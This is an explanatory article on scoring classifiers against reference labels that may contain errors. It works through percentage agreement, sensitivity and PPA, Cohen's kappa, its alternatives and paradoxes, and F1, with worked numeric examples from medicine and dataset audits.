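# Evaluating classifiers against reference labels that may be wrong: percentage agreement, F1 scores and their limits

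## Reference labels and the table that compares a classifier with them

A classifier sorts items into categories. It can be a program that marks emails as spam, a laboratory test that comes out positive or negative, or a doctor who reads scans for tumours. To evaluate a classifier, people usually have it classify items that already have answers, called reference labels, and count the matches. Reference labels are also called "gold labels", the "gold standard" or "ground truth".

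Those other names overstate how reliable reference labels are, since the person, procedure or machine that produced each label can make mistakes. The true label is the correct answer for an item, where one exists, and in most evaluations nobody observes it. Evaluators want to know a classifier's true performance, which is its score against the true labels, but they can compute only its apparent performance, which is its score against the reference labels. Diagnostic medicine has long faced this problem. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that the working assumption there is that the reference is 100% accurate, so every mismatch counts as an error by the test under study. They add that references this good are rare.

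### Where reference labels come from

The simplest source of reference labels is one annotator, a person who reads the item and picks a category. If several people label the same item, a rule such as majority vote combines their answers into one label. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found that majority voting was the normal practice. A probabilistic method, which can give more weight to more reliable annotators, was reported for only three datasets. Publications also often left out who did the annotating and how it was planned, which makes the labels hard for outsiders to judge.

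A more laborious procedure is adjudication, in which experts discuss an item they disagree on until they settle on one label. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* describes a typical version. Two senior physicians at each institution independently labelled reports by the type of error they contained, discussed their disagreements, and passed any that remained to a third. Discussion also carries a risk. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, point out that clinicians who can see colleagues' earlier diagnoses may drift towards them. Several experts may then agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement makes the error harder to notice.

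In medicine, reference labels sometimes come from a patient's later outcome or from a tissue sample. A later outcome is often the best label available, but it depends on the length of follow-up. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of MRI scans for early multiple sclerosis in which the reference was clinical follow-up, and the studies' average follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years. Studies with short follow-up tended to understate how well MRI recognises people without the disease, presumably because some patients with a suspicious scan had not yet become ill. Tissue samples are limited in a different way, because doctors take them selectively. In the ultrasound study, labels came from biopsy results for lesions that had a biopsy, mostly those at the suspicious end of the radiologists' scale, and from physicians' review for the rest. This follows clinical practice, but it probably gives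 the labels of suspicious and harmless-looking lesions different error rates, and an overall score averages across them.

Software can also extract labels from existing text. *Annotation-free multi-organ anomaly detection in abdominal CT using free-text radiology reports* uses software to extract abnormalities from radiologists' reports. Such a label can be wrong because the radiologist misread the scan or because the software misinterpreted the report. The researchers checked the software against a list that two radiology residents compiled by hand from the reports of 900 test cases. To check what the scans showed, they had only the opinions of additional radiologists, because not every case had a tissue diagnosis.

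Sometimes another model supplies the label, or even the model being tested. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists and commercial AI software* defined the correct reading of each animal's scan as the majority opinion of the radiologists and the AI together. A commentary on the study objects to this definition, which gave the AI a vote on whether its own readings were correct. Pavlou and colleagues call this incorporation bias, and it pushes scores up. Benchmarks for language models have a milder form of the problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that the most common source of bad labels among the items it inspected was the way the benchmarks were built, including the use of older automatic judges. An answer counts as correct because it satisfies the rule used to build the benchmark, even where the rejected answer is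 better. Mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also turn up in later benchmarks that reuse it, sometimes across many generated variants.

Whatever the source of the labels, counting matches shows how often a classifier agrees with them, but whether its answers are correct also depends on how good the labels are. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, a study of AI diagnosis of eye-surface tumours, used laboratory examination of the tissue as its main reference. It also recorded the consensus of three specialists who had not seen the tissue results, and treated agreement with the laboratory and agreement with the specialists as separate outcomes. An AI that made the same mistake as the specialists about a growth would therefore match their label but not the laboratory's. The laboratory's result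 can also be wrong, because a biopsy needle can miss the diseased part.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose for the moment that the true labels are available. Take 1,000 items, of which 100 are truly positive (they have the disease, or are spam) and 900 are truly negative. The classifier calls 90 of the 100 positives positive. It also calls 45 of the 900 negatives positive. Four counts describe everything that happened:

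| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier calls it positive | 90 true positives (TP) | 45 false positives (FP) | 135 |
| Classifier calls it negative | 10 false negatives (FN) | 855 true negatives (TN) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

"True" and "false" here describe whether the classifier was right, and "positive" and "negative" describe what it answered. A false negative is a positive item that the classifier missed. The common measures are all ratios of these counts:

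| Measure | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence: share of items that are positive | (TP + FN) / all | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Sensitivity, or recall: share of positive items that the classifier finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 90/100 = 0.90 |
| Specificity: share of negative items that it leaves alone | TN / (TN + FP) | 855/900 = 0.95 |
| Precision: share of its positive calls that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 90/135 = 0.67 |
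| Accuracy: share of all items that it gets right | (TP + TN) / all | 945/1,000 = 94.5% |

The same four counts give an accuracy of 94.5% but a precision of 0.67. The 45 false alarms are only 5% of the negative items, but they make up a third of the items the classifier labels positive because negative items are so numerous.

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one column of the table, so the balance between the columns does not affect them. Precision and accuracy use both columns, so they change with the balance. If 500 of the 1,000 items were positive and the classifier kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would produce 450 true positives and 25 false ones. Precision would rise to 0.95 and accuracy would fall to 92.5%.

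In a real evaluation the columns hold reference labels, which changes what the cells mean but not the arithmetic. An item in the "false positive" cell may be a false alarm or a positive item that the reference missed. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study of chest CT scans for COVID-19, which reported a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of only 25%. The reference was a single PCR test, which can come back negative early in the infection. Some patients with a suspicious scan and a negative PCR result may well have had the disease, and the researchers acknowledged that the true specificity could be higher, though the table alone cannot show by how much.

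### Sensitivity or positive percent agreement?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic tests before companies may sell them. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, meaning the "best available method for establishing the presence or absence of the target condition". A company that compares its test with anything else, such as an older product, calculates the same proportions but must give them different names. Positive percent agreement (PPA) is the share of reference positives that the new test also calls positive, and negative percent agreement (NPA) is the share of reference negatives that it also calls negative.

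The reasoning is that two tests can agree and both be wrong. The guidance makes the point with an invented study of 220 people, each of whom takes the new test, a comparison test that sometimes errs, and the reference standard:

| New test | Comparison test | People | Condition present | Condition absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
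| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests' results alone give a PPA of 40/44, or 90.9%, and an NPA of 171/176, or 97.2%. The last two columns give a sensitivity of 44/51, or 86.3%, and a specificity of 168/169, or 99.4%. The PPA therefore overstates the sensitivity, and the NPA understates the specificity. The new test is right about 8 of the 9 people on whom the tests disagree, though all 9 would count as its errors if the other test were assumed correct. Both tests are wrong about 7 people on whom they agree, and comparing their results can't reveal those errors.

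Unlike sensitivity, positive percent agreement (PPA) depends on prevalence. FDA reworks the example with four times as many healthy people, keeping both tests' behavior the same within each group. Sensitivity stays at 86.3%, but PPA drops from 90.9% to 76.8% because the comparison test's false positives now make up 16 of its 56 positive results, up from 4 of 44. Agreement also depends on which test supplies the denominator. In the original example, dividing the 40 people positive on both tests by the 45 positive on the new test, instead of the 44 positive on the comparison test, gives 88.9%, so "agreement between the tests" is ambiguous without a stated denominator.

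The guidance contains nonbinding recommendations and is still current. FDA's website lists it as final, and the agency's *Withdrawn or Expired Guidance*, a list of retired device documents with entries as late as March 2026, does not include it.

A weakness of the rule is that, by FDA's own account, opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators decide what counts as a reference standard, and a recognised standard may be known to fail for a non-negligible share of patients. "Sensitivity" in a medical paper therefore means that the evaluators had a reference their profession trusts, not that the reference was right. Machine-learning papers generally don't distinguish trusted references from other labels, and use "recall" regardless of label quality.

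### What is wrong with a wrong label

Klie and colleagues list published estimates of label error rates in well-known datasets: 5.8% for ImageNet (image recognition), 6.1% for the test part of CoNLL-2003 (finding names in text), 23.9% for TACRED (relations between people and organisations) and up to 30% for GoEmotions (sorting text by emotion). The errors are of more than one kind, and a single percentage does not distinguish them.

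*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) gives an unusually thorough breakdown for RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents by type. The dataset consists of 400,000 pages from American tobacco companies' files, which became public through litigation, in 16 categories such as letter, memo, invoice and resume. Its makers published no definitions of the categories. Nobody documented who assigned the labels, though the evidence points to staff at the library that hosted the files.

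The auditors therefore had to write criteria before they could call any label wrong. They read 1,000 documents from each category and described what they found. Some of the boundaries they drew were close to tie-breaks. Scanned cheques, for example, appear under both "budget" and "invoice". Cheques made up 8.8% of the budget documents and 3.8% of the invoices, so the criteria assign them to "budget". Seven undergraduate volunteers then went through all 400,000 documents over about two years, in batches of 1,000 from a single category, and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each one met the criteria for its label. The project lead reviewed every "no" and every "unsure", along with a sample of the "yes" answers. On a sample of 1,500 documents the annotators reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74. (This is a measure of agreement among several raters, corrected for chance, on which 1 is perfect.)

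| Verdict | Meaning | Share of documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | No category fits | 5.17% |
| Wrong | The label does not fit, and another category does | 3.84% |
| Mixed | The label fits, and so does at least one other category | 1.49% |
| Any of these | | 10.51% |
| Unsure | The review could not settle the matter | 0.98% |

These faults affect a score in different ways. Where a label is wrong, a classifier that gives the correct category loses a point and one that repeats the mistake gains a point. Where a document is mixed, a classifier loses a point for a good answer that differs from the label. An unknown document has no correct answer, and so no true label in the sense of the two-by-two table, but a classifier that matches its reference label still gains a point. Counting the unsure documents as errors would bring the total to 11.48%.

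Error rates also vary widely by class, at 1.48% for resumes and 31.26% for letters. So only about 69 of every 100 pages in a table's "letter" column are letters by the audit's criteria. Of the 3,878 pages labeled "letter" that the auditors could reassign, 3,253 were memos.

How reliable the 10.5% figure is depends on the criteria, and Larson and Leach acknowledge that another team would draw some boundaries differently, especially the one between letters and memos. Under their criteria, the figure is more likely too low than too high, because the lead re-examined every alleged error but only some of the labels that passed. They had earlier estimated the rate without mixed documents at 8.1% from a sample of 16,000 training documents, and the full review of the training documents found 8.97%.

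The model with the highest reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP scores 98.8%, so its predictions differ from the labels on 1.2% of the test pages. About 9% of the collection has a wrong label, not counting mixed documents, whose label is at least one of the right answers. If the test pages have the same share of wrong labels, the model must have predicted the wrong label on at least 7.8% of them. It could learn to do this because the training pages are mislabelled in the same ways.

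## Percentage agreement and the correction for chance

The best model's 98.8% on RVL-CDIP is a percentage agreement, the share of items on which two sets of labels match. Evaluators call this accuracy when they treat one set as correct. Percentage agreement is easy to compute for any number of categories, but it becomes misleading when one category is much more common than the rest.

In the running example, the classifier's accuracy is 94.5%. A program that calls every item negative matches the reference on 900 of the 1,000 items, or 90%. So only 4.5 percentage points separate a classifier that finds 90 of the 100 positive items from a program that finds none. If only 10 of the 1,000 items were positive, the same program would score 99%.

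Splitting the agreement by class, into positive and negative percent agreement (PPA and NPA), exposes the difference at once:

| | Percentage agreement | PPA | NPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier | 94.5% | 90% | 95% |
| A program that calls everything negative | 90% | 0% | 100% |

Percentage agreement is an average of PPA and NPA, weighted by the size of each class. If 10% of items are positive, PPA is 0.90 and NPA is 0.95, then percentage agreement is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.945. NPA gets nine tenths of the weight because nine tenths of the items are negative.

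PPA and NPA need one set of labels to serve as the reference. For two raters of equal standing, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed a similar pair of figures in 1990, as Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) recount in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. Agreement on the positive class is twice the number of items both raters labeled positive, divided by the total number of positive labels they gave. In the running example, this is 180/235, or 0.77, which is also the classifier's F1 score. Agreement on the negative class, calculated the same way, is 1,710/1,765, or 0.97.

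Many evaluators still want one number. *Automatic Detection of Microsleep Episodes With Deep Learning*, a study of programs that spot brief lapses into sleep, explains that accuracy is useless when a person is awake for most of a recording. It says sensitivity and specificity would show this, but uses Cohen's kappa because a single figure is more convenient.

### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960 as a measure of agreement between two judges. It counts only the agreement above the level expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated.

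In the running example the classifier calls 13.5% of items positive, and the reference calls 10% positive. If the two were unrelated, both would say "positive" on 0.135 × 0.10 = 0.0135 of the items. Both would say "negative" on 0.865 × 0.90 = 0.7785 of them. The expected agreement is the sum, 0.792. Kappa then rescales the observed agreement so that this level becomes 0 and perfect agreement becomes 1:

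kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.945 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792) = 0.153 / 0.208 = 0.74

For the program that calls everything negative, the expected agreement is 0 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90 = 0.90. The observed agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is 0. A negative kappa means the labels match less often than unrelated labels would. The same method works for more than two categories, with one product for each category in the expected agreement.

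The meaning of "chance" in this correction is disputed. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a handbook chapter by the statistician Kilem Gwet, distinguishes two ways an unsure rater might guess. The rater could toss a coin between the categories, or guess each category in proportion to how often they use it overall. Cohen's formula fits the second kind of guessing and applies it to every item, including those that nobody would need to guess. Gwet objects that multiplying the two raters' rates gives a probability of agreement only if their answers are independent. Two competent raters looking at the same item do not give independent answers, so in Gwet's view the product has no particular meaning for them.

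Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, go further and call any claim about how chance ratings are distributed "hopelessly arbitrary". They see no reason why someone rating blindly would happen to use the categories exactly as often as the raters under study. Still, they keep kappa, under a different reading. The formula can also be written as

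kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement) = 1 − 0.055/0.208 = 0.74

Erdmann and colleagues show that in this form kappa measures reliability, the share of the variation in the answers that comes from real differences between the items. This interpretation doesn't assume that anyone is guessing, but it makes kappa depend on the mix of items as well as on the raters. The annotators who audited RVL-CDIP also reached a kappa of 0.74, the same as in the running example. This doesn't show whether they were as good as the classifier, because the items and the mix of answers were different.

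### Other definitions of chance

Most of the rival coefficients keep Cohen's formula and replace the expected agreement.

Scott's pi, which is older than kappa, pools the two raters' labels. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* defines Cohen's kappa as allowing each rater a different rate of positive answers, and Scott's pi as assuming that they share one. In the running example, the shared rate is the average of 13.5% and 10%, or 11.75%. The expected agreement is 0.1175² + 0.8825² = 0.793, so pi is 0.735, against 0.736 for Cohen's kappa. The two differ much only when the raters use the categories at very different rates. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to any number of raters, using the share of rater pairs who agree on an item.

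Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. For two categories, *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark about which parts of a text to redact, gives the expected disagreement as 2 × n₀ × n₁ / (n × (n − 1)), where n is the total number of answers from all raters, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of answers in each category. The running example has 2,000 answers, 235 positive and 1,765 negative, so the expected disagreement is 0.2075 and alpha is 0.735. With two raters, alpha differs from Scott's pi only because of the n − 1, which matters only in small samples.

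Gwet's AC1 differs much more from Cohen's kappa. With two categories and a pooled positive rate p, its chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), which is Scott's expected *dis*agreement. Gwet reasoned that raters guess only on hard items, that a guess matches half the time, and that very lopsided answers suggest few hard items. The chance term is therefore largest, at 0.5, when the classes are balanced, and falls towards zero as one class becomes dominant. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) notes that this term cannot exceed 0.5 even if some of the raters answer at random. The last common choice, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), fixes chance agreement at 0.5 for two categories.

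Applied to the running example and to the program that calls everything negative, the formulas give:

| Coefficient | Expected agreement for the classifier | Score of the classifier | Score of the program that calls everything negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.792 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa | 0.793 | 0.73 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.793 | 0.73 | −0.05 |
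| PABAK | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.207 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

A program that never finds a positive item scores 0.89 on AC1. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another coefficient, Bangdiwala's B, which divides the sum of the squared agreement counts by the sum of the products of the two raters' totals. The same program scores 0.90 on B.

Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, get a similar result for human-like raters. They simulated annotators who ignored the items and answered "yes" at random 80% of the time. The coefficient with Scott's pooled baseline averaged −0.004, PABAK 0.36 and AC1 0.53. When the annotators answered "yes" half the time, all three were close to zero. Menzner and Leidner don't count this as a failure of AC1, because zero means something different under each definition of chance. They are right, but the AC1 of 0.53 here is not evidence that the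 raters looked at the items. AC1 does have a practical advantage, because in other simulations they cite it often varied less from sample to sample than kappa did. They advise choosing a coefficient before seeing the results and publishing the raw agreement beside it.

Another weakness of fixed baselines is that adding categories nobody uses can raise the score. The general form of PABAK, for example, sets chance agreement at 1/q, where q is the number of categories. Gwet dismisses this as malpractice by the researcher that needs no statistical repair, but it can also happen without bad intent. In a small example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators marked four news sentences for 31 kinds of bias, making a separate yes-or-no decision for each. They never used 20 of the 31 kinds. Dropping those 20 lowers AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65 and PABAK from 0.83 to 0.52, but leaves the pooled-baseline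 coefficient at 0.23. Whether the 20 belong in the calculation depends on whether the annotators really considered them, which can't be determined from their answers.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti pointed out in 1990 that two raters can agree on most items and still get a low kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate this with invented tables for 100 items:

| | Both say yes | They disagree | Both say no | Agreement | Expected | Kappa |
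| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 40 | 15 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Mostly yes | 80 | 15 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
| Almost all yes | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

Kappa can be low even when percentage agreement is high, which is known as the kappa paradox. As one answer becomes more common, the agreement expected by chance rises, so the same number of disagreements lowers kappa more.

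Feinstein and Cicchetti also described a second paradox, in which raters who say yes at different rates can get a higher kappa than raters who say yes at similar rates. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, the raters agree on 60 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater says yes to 60 items and the other to 70, and 0.26 when one says yes to 60 and the other to 30.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993 that anyone who reports kappa should add two indices. The prevalence index is the number of joint yeses minus the number of joint noes, divided by the number of items. The bias index is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, divided in the same way. Both paradoxes follow from one identity:

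expected agreement = (1 + prevalence index² − bias index²) / 2

A lopsided mix of answers raises the expected agreement and so lowers kappa, while a difference in how often the raters give each answer lowers the expected agreement and raises kappa. In the running example the prevalence index is −0.765 and the bias index is 0.035, which again gives a kappa of 0.792. PABAK is the value of kappa when both indices are set to zero.

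Real data in *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bangla, almost exactly match the third table. Two raters judged whether to endorse each question-answer pair. Each endorsed 95.0% of the pairs, and their verdicts matched on 90.4%. Cohen's kappa was −0.011, AC1 was 0.894 and PABAK was 0.808. *BanTMedQA* reports all of these figures and does not claim high chance-corrected agreement.

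The kappa is still informative. If each rater rejected 5% of the pairs and they disagreed on 9.6%, they must have both rejected only about 0.2%. Two raters who each rejected 5% at random would both reject about 0.25%. These figures therefore give no sign that the raters objected to the same pairs, which matters because the exercise was meant to find the bad pairs.

### LongEmo: 85% agreement and an alpha of 0.13

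*LongEmo* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,975 questions about people's emotions in long videos, some about a single scene and others about a whole episode. Two reviewers independently assessed each question and its reference answer. Their initial decisions matched on 84.86% of the scene questions and 71.25% of the episode questions, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.133 and 0.118.

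If each decision was a plain accept or reject, and acceptance was the more common, these figures determine the rest of the table:

| | Scene questions | Episode questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 84.86% | 71.25% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Rejections as a share of all decisions | 9.7% | 20.5% |
| Questions that both reviewers rejected | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| The same, if their decisions were unrelated | 0.9% | 4.2% |
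| Chance that one reviewer rejected a question, given that the other did | 22% | 30% |

Alpha can be calculated from the third and last rows. A scene question had a 9.7% chance of rejection overall and a 22% chance if the other reviewer had rejected it. The increase from 9.7% to 22% is 13% of the possible increase from 9.7% to 100%, which gives the alpha of 0.133.

The low alpha therefore describes the reviewers accurately. They agreed on most questions because they both accepted most of them, but when one objected, the other usually didn't. The 84.86% agreement barely reflects this.

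Alpha does not show which reviewer was right, though. Each may have caught real faults that the other overlooked, in which case they probably both missed others. Or they may have objected to sound questions as a matter of taste, which would waste effort but do little harm to the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues sent disputed questions back to the original annotator and kept a question only if both reviewers accepted it. This addressed every objection the reviewers raised. But one reviewer rejected about 8% of the scene questions that the other had accepted, so a third reviewer would presumably have rejected some of the questions that passed.

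In other data a low alpha really is an artefact. *RedactionBench* calculated alpha separately for text that annotators are supposed to redact and for harmless text in between. Within each group nearly all the answers should be the same, so the expected disagreement is close to zero and alpha is low however well the annotators do. The paper reports these alphas as a "negative control" to show this failure, and then uses another measure. Grouping the text this way removes the differences that the annotators had to detect. A plain percentage is enough to measure how often they give the expected answer within each group.

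*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares AI systems from different providers. Their diagnoses matched 95.1% of the time, but because one category dominated, the agreement expected by chance was 93.0% and kappa was 0.29. The paper calls kappa the more honest figure, but bases its argument on how agreement changes across subgroups of the data rather than on either number. That seems wise, since a single coefficient can't show where the agreement comes from. For tasks with many categories, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends also calculating kappa for each category, because an average can hide the paradox of high agreement and low kappa within one of them.

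### Should a score against a reference be corrected for chance?

Cohen designed kappa for two judges of equal standing. Machine-learning researchers adopted it to score classifiers, treating the reference labels as the second judge, and popular software packages include it.

The do-nothing program illustrates the case for kappa. *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors*, a review of work in education, recommends kappa for unbalanced classes and for tasks with several classes, because accuracy can mislead there and kappa compares the classifier with one that answers at random. Another argument is that kappa's paradoxes matter less in machine learning. Clinicians struggle to interpret a single kappa value, but machine-learning researchers mostly want to rank several classifiers on the same reference labels.

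Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, describe that last argument and reject it. They claim that a worse classifier can get a higher kappa, and they compare kappa with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones. For two classes, kappa is the harmonic mean and MCC the geometric mean of the same two quantities. In the running example these are 0.88 and 0.63, which makes kappa 0.74 and MCC 0.75.

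In one of their examples, a classifier has one true positive, one true negative, one false positive and a growing number of false negatives. With 3 false negatives, kappa is −0.20 and MCC is −0.25. With 100, MCC falls to −0.49, as it should, but kappa rises to −0.02.

The example is correct, but it proves less than the title suggests. In a two-class table, this reversal happens only when kappa is already below zero, meaning that the classifier does worse than unrelated labels would. When kappa is positive, extra false negatives always lower it. The number of positive items also grows with the number of false negatives, so the classifiers are compared on different test sets. On a fixed set of two-class reference labels, correcting one mistake without making new ones always raises kappa.

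Erdmann and colleagues make an objection that bites in ordinary cases: kappa mixes the quality of the classifier with the prevalence of the classes. The running classifier, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 throughout, gets these scores at three levels of prevalence:

| Share of positive items | Percentage agreement | Kappa | PPA | NPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
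| 10% | 94.5% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 94.95% | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Although the classifier has not changed, percentage agreement rises slightly and kappa falls sharply. The table assumes correct reference labels; errors in them also change kappa. When positives are very rare, kappa also changes little when raters miss more cases. Erdmann and colleagues consider two raters who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, at a prevalence of 1%, which gives a kappa of 0.14. If their sensitivity fell to 0.75, each would miss five times as many cases, but kappa would drop only to about 0.09.

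Kappa also gives each kind of mistake a weight that nobody chose. Suppose another classifier makes 55 mistakes on the running example, as the first one does, but with 45 missed positives and 10 false alarms. Its accuracy is also 94.5%, but its kappa is lower, at 0.64. Ranking it below the first classifier is probably right in a cancer clinic, but may well be wrong for a spam filter, where a false alarm means a lost email.

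Erdmann and colleagues advise against kappa when a trustworthy reference exists, and recommend estimating sensitivity and specificity instead. For two classes, I think they are right. PPA and NPA expose the do-nothing program just as well as kappa does, since its PPA is zero, and they let the reader decide which mistakes matter. With a dozen classes, the case for a single summary number is stronger, and kappa is at least better than accuracy at exposing a classifier that has only learned which class is common.

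### Verbal scales

In 1977 Landis and Koch gave ranges of kappa names that researchers still quote: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

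These verbal labels can change even when the classifier doesn't, because kappa depends on prevalence. In the table above, the same classifier is "almost perfect" at 50% prevalence, "substantial" at 10% and "fair" at 1%. On a second scale, from Fleiss and colleagues, any kappa below 0.40 is "poor". Erdmann and colleagues describe two diagnostic procedures that this scale ranks in the wrong order, at least for a doctor who cares about false alarms. The first procedure's positive results are right 80% of the time, but its kappa is 0.39, which is "poor". The second procedure's positive results are right only 70% of the time, but the condition is more common among its patients, and its kappa is 0.48, which is "fair to good". For both procedures, about 95% of negative results are right.

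Landis and Koch's verbal grades are even less stable in small samples. Erdmann and colleagues cite an example with 100 subjects and two raters in which changing a single answer lowers kappa from 1.0 to 0.66. This happens when only two of the 100 subjects are positive. From simulations, they conclude that with 100 subjects, two raters, a prevalence below 10% and a specificity above 0.90, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is nearly always more than 0.35 wide. Such an interval can easily cover three of the grades.

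Some researchers also apply Landis and Koch's scale to other coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against doing so with AC1, whose values are not comparable with kappa's. On that scale, the program that calls everything negative would have an "almost perfect" AC1.

### Two raters can agree and both be wrong

Reliability is agreement between two raters, and validity is agreement between a rater and the truth. Correcting a reliability measure for chance does not make it a measure of validity. In the FDA's hypothetical study of 220 people, Cohen's kappa between the two tests is 0.87, although both are wrong about the same 7 people. Those shared errors count as agreement, so they raise kappa.

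Low agreement is just as ambiguous. If one of two raters is always right and the other is careless, kappa is low even though the first rater's labels are perfect. Menzner and Leidner therefore describe agreement as a check on the annotation process. Low agreement can reveal unclear guidelines or annotators who use the categories differently, but high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are valid. They add that it also doesn't limit how well a classifier trained on those labels can perform.

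## F1 for each class and its averages

Machine-learning researchers often condense the two-by-two table into an F1 score instead of kappa. F1 scores one class at a time. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the running example, F1 is 0.77 for the positive class and 0.97 if an evaluator makes the negatives the class of interest. Cicchetti and Feinstein's method for raters of equal standing gives the same two figures. The macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.87.

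The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the smaller of the two. A program that calls all 1,000 items positive has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of these is 0.55, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. A program that calls everything negative gets an F1 of 0 for the positive class but 0.95 for the negative class.

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, traces the formula to an index that the biologist Lee Dice published in 1945 to measure how much two sets overlap. The computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen arrived at it again in the 1970s to rate search systems, and two series of text-processing competitions then made it popular.

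### Swapping the classifier and the reference

F1 stays the same when the classifier and the reference swap roles. False positives become false negatives and vice versa, so precision and recall trade values and their harmonic mean does not change. *RLIMS-P*, a study of software that extracts facts about proteins from research papers, uses this property to compare two curators who annotated the same 34 abstracts. Their F1 score is the same whichever curator is treated as the gold standard.

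F1 therefore measures how much two sets of positive calls overlap, but not which set is right. The classifier in the running example would score 0.77 whether all 55 mistakes were its own or all were in the labels. Accuracy and kappa have the same symmetry.

Powers objects that dividing the overlap by the average size of the two sets makes sense for two raters who should use the category equally often, but not for comparing a system with the real labels. This objection assumes that the labels are correct. When they may be wrong, treating the two sets alike is more appropriate than using the term "recall", which treats the labels as the truth. Powers concedes that gold standards are "usually rather tarnished".

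### When nobody can count the negatives

Calculating kappa requires a count of the items that both raters call negative, and some tasks have no such count. Suppose two people highlight the important phrases in a document. A phrase can start and end anywhere, so there is no definite number of phrases that neither person highlighted. Similarly, nobody knows how many irrelevant web pages two search engines both left out of their results.

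Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, proposed F1 for such cases, and showed that kappa approaches F1 as the number of negatives grows. The reason is visible in kappa's formula for a two-by-two table:

kappa = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)]

When TN is very large, the products without it hardly matter. What remains is 2TP × TN on top and (2TP + FP + FN) × TN below. TN cancels, which leaves F1. In the running example, with the other three counts fixed:

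| True negatives | Kappa | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 0.542 | 0.766 |
| 855 | 0.736 | 0.766 |
| 8,550 | 0.763 | 0.766 |
| 85,500 | 0.766 | 0.766 |

Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, also shows that kappa approaches F1 as the number of joint negatives grows. In this example, two raters agree on 227 positives and disagree on 81 items, which gives an F1 of 0.849. Kappa is 0.675 with 192 joint negatives and rises towards 0.849 as that number increases to almost 40,000.

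When negatives are practically countless, F1 needs no correction for chance, because two raters choosing at random would almost never pick the same item. An evaluator can use F1 to check how consistent the experts behind a gold standard are, and can compare a classifier's F1 with the F1 between the experts.

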